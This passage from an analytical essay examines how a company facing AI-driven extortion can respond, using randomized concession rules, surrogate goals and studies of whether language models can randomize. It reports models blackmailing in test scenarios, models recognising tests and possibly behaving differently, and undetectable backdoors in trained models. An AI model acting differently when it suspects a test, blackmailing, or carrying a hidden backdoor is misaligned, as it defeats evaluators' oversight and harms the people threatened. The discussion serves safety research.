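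The company can't use these rates to estimate how often it would wrongly accuse a blind committer, because every model in the benchmark had a hidden behavior and the investigator's ten guesses could include many wrong ones. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might use the tools better.

### Models that recognize a test

In *From 8B to Frontier*, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic blackmailed the executive in at most 1% of runs under every set of instructions. The post attributes this to better training. A commenter suggests the models may have noticed that the scenario was artificial, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did identify it as a test in its reasoning. Both explanations could be partly right, and the rates alone don't show how much each contributed.

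If a model recognizes both versions of the company's test, it may threaten nobody, and the company learns nothing. It is more dangerous if the model recognizes one version more often than the other. Suppose a model threatens 60% of companies, whether they pay or refuse, but never makes a threat when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in half of the runs with a paying company and in 96% of the runs with a refusing one, the company will see threats in 30% and 2.4% of runs. The company will then mistake a blind committer for a responsive threatener, refuse to pay, and lose 100.

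The company can reduce this risk by building both versions from real records and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions a test more often in one than the other. If it has logs of the model's real threats, it should also check that the model behaves the same way in the reconstruction.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Some limits are mathematical, and better tools would not remove them. A backdoor is a hidden feature that changes a model's output when someone who knows the secret alters the input in a particular way. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a dishonest trainer can put a backdoor into any machine learning model so that nobody can find it by running the model. For certain training methods, even someone with the weights and the training data can't find it. The proofs assume, as is standard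 in cryptography, that some problems would take any computer impractically long to solve.

The stronger result covers specific methods for training classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and does not automatically extend to language models. It also doesn't cover every kind of backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted by corrupting the training data don't have this protection.

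A backdoor of this kind would also add little to what the extortionist can already do. In principle, the model could threaten refusers in every test and spare them in real life whenever the extortionist supplied the secret input. But the extortionist would have to mark each refuser by hand, and could just as well leave them off the list of targets. Inspecting the weights would not reveal that either.

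The result is more worrying for a company that buys a model to decide how to answer threats, because whoever trained the model could have kept a secret way to make it pay. But the company may not need to find the backdoor. In 2025, Goldwasser and three other colleagues published work on removing backdoors without detecting them, which would be enough if the company only wants its own model to be safe. Removing a backdoor would not help with the extortionist's model, because a cleaned copy is no longer the model that made the threat.

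## Policies that do not need to identify the adversary

A disguise may defeat any of these tests, so the company could instead adopt a policy that leaves a responsive threatener nothing to gain, even if the company doesn't recognize it.

### Yielding just rarely enough

The idea comes from bargaining. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) considers two agents that play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and can read each other's code. Each gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. One agent proposes a pattern of play that gives it 14 and its partner 9. The partner is better off with 9 than with 8, but if it accepts, every agent that reads its code will propose the same pattern.

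Yudkowsky's rule is to accept less than a fair result only if the other side also gets less than a fair result. Suppose the first agent honestly believes that 13 for itself and 11 for its partner is fair. The partner, who thinks 12 each is fair, should refuse that split but can accept 11 for the first agent and 10 for itself. Both then get more than 8, and the first agent gains nothing by holding out for more than 12.

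Yudkowsky later used chance to get the same effect. Suppose two players are dividing 10 in the ultimatum game, the responder thinks 5 is fair, and the proposer offers 4, keeping 6. If the responder accepted with probability 5/6, the proposer would get 6 × 5/6 = 5 on average, the same as from a fair offer. The responder therefore accepts slightly less often, so the proposer gets less on average than from a fair offer. The responder still gets about 3.3 on average, whereas a responder who rejects every unfair offer gets nothing. If the proposer offers only 1, the responder accepts with probability just under 5/9.

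Other rules also make unfair offers unprofitable. For example, the responder could accept an offer of 4 with probability 4/10, an offer of 5 with probability 5/10, and so on. The proposer would still do best to offer 5, but the responder would turn down half of the fair offers. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the responder accepts as often as possible without rewarding unfair offers.

Supporters have extended the rule to threats, using a version of Chicken. If neither driver swerves, each loses 100. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. A fair coin toss to decide who swerves is worth 2 to each driver on average. Under the rule, if one driver instead commits to going straight, the other swerves 97% of the time. The committed driver then gets 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85 on average, which is less than 2. Committing beats the coin toss only if the other driver swerves more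 than 102/105 of the time, or about 97.1%. Against a committed opponent, a driver who follows the rule loses about 4 on average. Always swerving would lose only 1 but would reward the commitment, and never swerving would lose 100.

The driver can yield so often because a crash is also a disaster for the committed opponent. The driver responds the same way no matter how early the opponent committed, so an opponent who knows the rule has no reason to commit sooner. The symmetry objection still applies, since an opponent may commit without considering the rule.

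### The rule applied to extortion

With the earlier figures, the critical false concession rate is one third. Suppose the company pays every adversary with probability just under one third, without trying to tell them apart. Responsive threateners then stay away. Blind committers, who are 5% of adversaries, each cost the company ⅓ × 10 + ⅔ × 100 = 70 on average, so it loses 3.5 per encounter, compared with 5 if it refused everyone.

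This policy beats refusing everyone, regardless of what share of adversaries are blind committers. It beats paying everyone, which costs 10, only if less than a seventh of adversaries are blind committers. The company therefore needs a rough idea of how common they are, but it doesn't have to identify any of them.

The same method can make a poor test useful. The lax test labels 40% of responsive threateners and 80% of blind committers as blind, and always paying those labeled blind costs the company 62.2 per encounter. If the company instead pays them with probability just under 5/6, a responsive threatener gets paid less than a third of the time (0.4 × 5/6) and stays away. The company then pays about two thirds of blind committers and loses 2.0 per encounter.

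| Policy | Chance of paying a responsive threatener | Chance of paying a blind committer | Expected loss per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Pay everyone just under ⅓ of the time | just under ⅓ | just under ⅓ | 3.5 |
| Lax test, always pay those labeled blind | 40% | 80% | 62.2 |
| Lax test, pay those labeled blind just under ⅚ of the time | just under ⅓ | just under ⅔ | 2.0 |
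| Fairly good test, always pay those labeled blind | 10% | 80% | 1.4 |
| Fairly good test, also pay a quarter of the others | 32.5% | 85% | 1.2 |

Randomizing is also useful when the company doesn't know how good its test is. Suppose again that α is either 0.1 or 0.4. If the company pays just under 5/6 of those labeled blind, it loses 2.0 in either case. That is only 0.6 more than it would lose by trusting a test that was fairly good, and it avoids the risk of losing 62.2.

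### What the rule requires

These results depend on knowing the extortionist's payoffs. If a refusal costs the extortionist 4 instead of 5, the critical rate falls to 4/14, or about 29%. A company that pays a third of the time then attracts every responsive threatener and loses about 70 per encounter. Paying only 20% of the time leaves a margin. It costs 4.1 and is safe as long as a refusal costs extortionists more than 2.5. The rate should also fall as the demand rises, to less than 20% for a demand of 20. Extortionists have an incentive to exaggerate how much a refusal would hurt them, because a company that believes them can pay more often.

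Supporters of the rule advise refusing if you know nothing about the other side's payoffs. The payoffs that matter are those of the responsive threateners that the policy should deter. No such threatener is behind a landslide, so the advice does not apply to a driver deciding whether to swerve to avoid one, although taken literally it would rule out swerving.

The company must also convince extortionists that it will really leave the decision to chance. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that others can check by watching what happens, such as a promise never to take a certain action. A promise to pay with probability one third can't be checked this way in a single encounter, because both paying and refusing are consistent with it. The company also has a strong motive to cheat, because it can still save 90 by paying when the draw calls for refusal.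 An extortionist who expects this will make the threat. To address this, the company could announce in advance that a public lottery, held after each threat arrives, will decide its answer. Anyone who learned of a payment could then check it against the lottery. The directors might still struggle to explain to customers that a lottery had decided whether to protect their records.

A policy that does well on average can still be a poor choice when the harm is catastrophic. If publication would cost the company 10,000, paying a third of the time would cost about 333 per encounter, while paying everyone would cost only 10. Paying a third of the time would be better only if fewer than about 0.15% of adversaries were blind committers. In the game of Chicken, a driver who swerves 97% of the time against 23 committed opponents has about a 50% chance of at least one crash, and may not survive the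 first.

The rule also assumes a definition of a fair outcome, which Yudkowsky calls "magical". He acknowledges that there is no standard way to compare how much two agents value things. *Cooperative Oracles*, which formalizes the 2013 idea, gives each player its own set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. In ordinary extortion, the fair outcome is clearly that nobody makes a threat. But suppose a former contractor threatens to publish the records unless the company pays 10, and says it owes 8 for past work. If the debt is real, the company can pay up to about 87% of the time without making the threat more profitable than a fair settlement, but if the debt is invented, the limit is still one third.

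When both sides are honest but disagree about what is fair, some deals will fail. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposes avoiding this by giving each side the share that the other considers fair for it. In the earlier example, the agents would get 12 and 11, which is better for both than 11 and 10. But under this scheme an agent's idea of fairness affects only the other side's payoff, so a spiteful agent could lower that payoff without lowering its own. Moving toward the other side's idea of fairness after repeated rejections would also reduce failures, but it could reward anyone who pretends to want more.

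### Whether language models can randomize

If the company lets a language model answer for it, the model has to pay the right fraction of the time. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one task, each model had to choose between two letters with stated probabilities from 1% to 99%. When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned before answering, they almost always chose the more likely letter. Haiku and Gemini always did, and Luna did in all but 6 of 960 replies.

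The effect of this error on the shipping company depends on the model's instruction. A model told to pay a third of the time would almost never pay, so the company would lose about 5 per encounter instead of 3.5. A model told to pay 5/6 of the adversaries that the lax test labels blind would pay nearly all of them. Responsive threateners would return, and the company would lose about 62 instead of 2.

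The models can calculate the right probability and still fail to act on it. In one problem from *Failure to Mix* (2025), the right answer was to choose one option 40% of the time. The model worked this out correctly in all 100 runs, but all five models tested chose that option close to 0% of the time.

Showing the models their earlier choices didn't fix the problem. Foster's sequences had ten decisions each, with a stated probability of one third for the less likely letter. In 44 of 48 sequences, Gemma 4 chose that letter exactly three times, which independent random choices would do in only about 12. An extortionist who had watched the company's first nine answers could often have predicted the tenth.

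A tool that supplied random numbers largely solved the problem. The models' average error fell from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0, about as low as the sample sizes allow. But the models didn't always use the tool when they had to choose their own strategy. Foster also had them play a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Gemma 4 used the tool in 98% of decisions when the game was symmetric, but in only 7% when one prize was larger. Even with the tool available, an opponent who had studied a model's play could earn about 4% to 14% more than against ideal play for four of the six models, with no clear gain against the other two, Haiku and Luna.

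Foster did not test the three companies' strongest models, which might do better. When the right strategy is known, Foster recommends stating the probabilities and supplying the tool. The company could go further and have ordinary software make the draw and carry out the result, so the model only labels the threats.

### A learned detector of exploitation

One proposed fix for the bullies and cowards in *The Commitment Races problem* is to give each agent a classifier trained to recognize exploitation. The agent applies the classifier to situations it imagines and rules out any action that would probably let someone exploit it. It wouldn't need an exact theory of fairness, and it could learn from the norms human cultures have developed for dealing with bullies.

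The classifier still makes mistakes, and an adversary could search for a form of exploitation that it misses. The proposal would count any result of such a search as exploitation too. The agent would then be vulnerable mainly to adversaries that had secretly simulated it, but a competent extortionist would keep the simulation secret. A more flexible version could revise what it counts as exploitation over time, checking each revision for signs that someone was trying to exploit it.

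A critic raises the symmetry objection again, since the proposal works only if would-be exploiters adjust to it. A supporter answers that an agent that never gives in to threats can't be exploited through them, because nobody gains by threatening it. But adversaries that are already committed can still hurt it, and the supporter concedes that if there are enough of them, resisting exploitation may do the agent more harm than good. In the shipping company example, the detector's value depends on the share of blind committers and on how many of them it mistakes for exploiters.

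### Surrogate goals

A threat can do a lot of damage even if its target does not give in. Surrogate goals are meant to reduce that damage. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a blog post in 2017.

Suppose the shipping company leaves its negotiations to an AI agent, and makes the agent care as much about the extortionist burning 5 units of their own money as about the publication of the records. The extortionist can then threaten to burn the money instead of publishing the records, with the same chance of getting paid. If the agent refuses, the extortionist burns the money, and the company loses nothing.

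The extortionist needs a small reason to prefer the new threat, and DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a policy that provides one. For example, the agent could be as likely to pay when the extortionist threatens to burn 4.9 as when the extortionist threatens a publication that would cost the extortionist 5. The extortionist then saves 0.1 whenever the agent refuses. Both sides do better than before, and they don't need to agree on what is fair.

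A surrogate goal would help most when the company's attempt at deterrence has failed. Under the lax test, for example, the company would lose 5.2 per encounter instead of 62.2 if all responsive threateners threatened to burn money. But the goal won't change the behavior of malfunctioning software or of a blind committer whose program can only publish records. The company doesn't need to identify the adversary to use a surrogate goal, but the goal reduces the harm only if the adversary notices it and can change its threat.

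In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) consider making the agent less willing to yield to ordinary threats, so that adversaries target the surrogate goal instead. They point out that this could backfire if an adversary ignores the surrogate goal, for example out of incompetence. The version they tested leaves responses to ordinary threats unchanged, so the company handles blind committers no worse than before.

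Each of the 101 scenarios had an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money (the surrogate threat), and a pointless threat. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumors about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in an online directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn its own money. The aim was for a model to give in to the surrogate threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

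Simply explaining surrogate goals in the instructions worked poorly. Training the model on examples worked much better, as did a three-step method in which the model decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and then answers the rewritten version without seeing the original. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In situations where someone might burn money for reasons unrelated to a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 points for the trained model.

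The experiments used old models, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite the threats so often that the three-step method produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. No adversary chose between the two kinds of threat, so the study shows that a model can treat them alike, but not that real threateners would switch.

An extortionist would switch only if convinced that the agent cares about the burned money. They might also worry that the company will refuse more often now that refusing does it less harm. One possible safeguard, which DiGiovanni calls participation independence, is that a party bargains exactly as it would have if the other side had not taken part in the arrangement. But the extortionist would have to verify how the agent would have answered an ordinary threat, which is as hard to observe as what the extortionist would have done if they had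 expected a refusal. Surrogate goals may work only if the company adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise the company could first commit to a very tough position and then use the surrogate goal to avoid the consequences.
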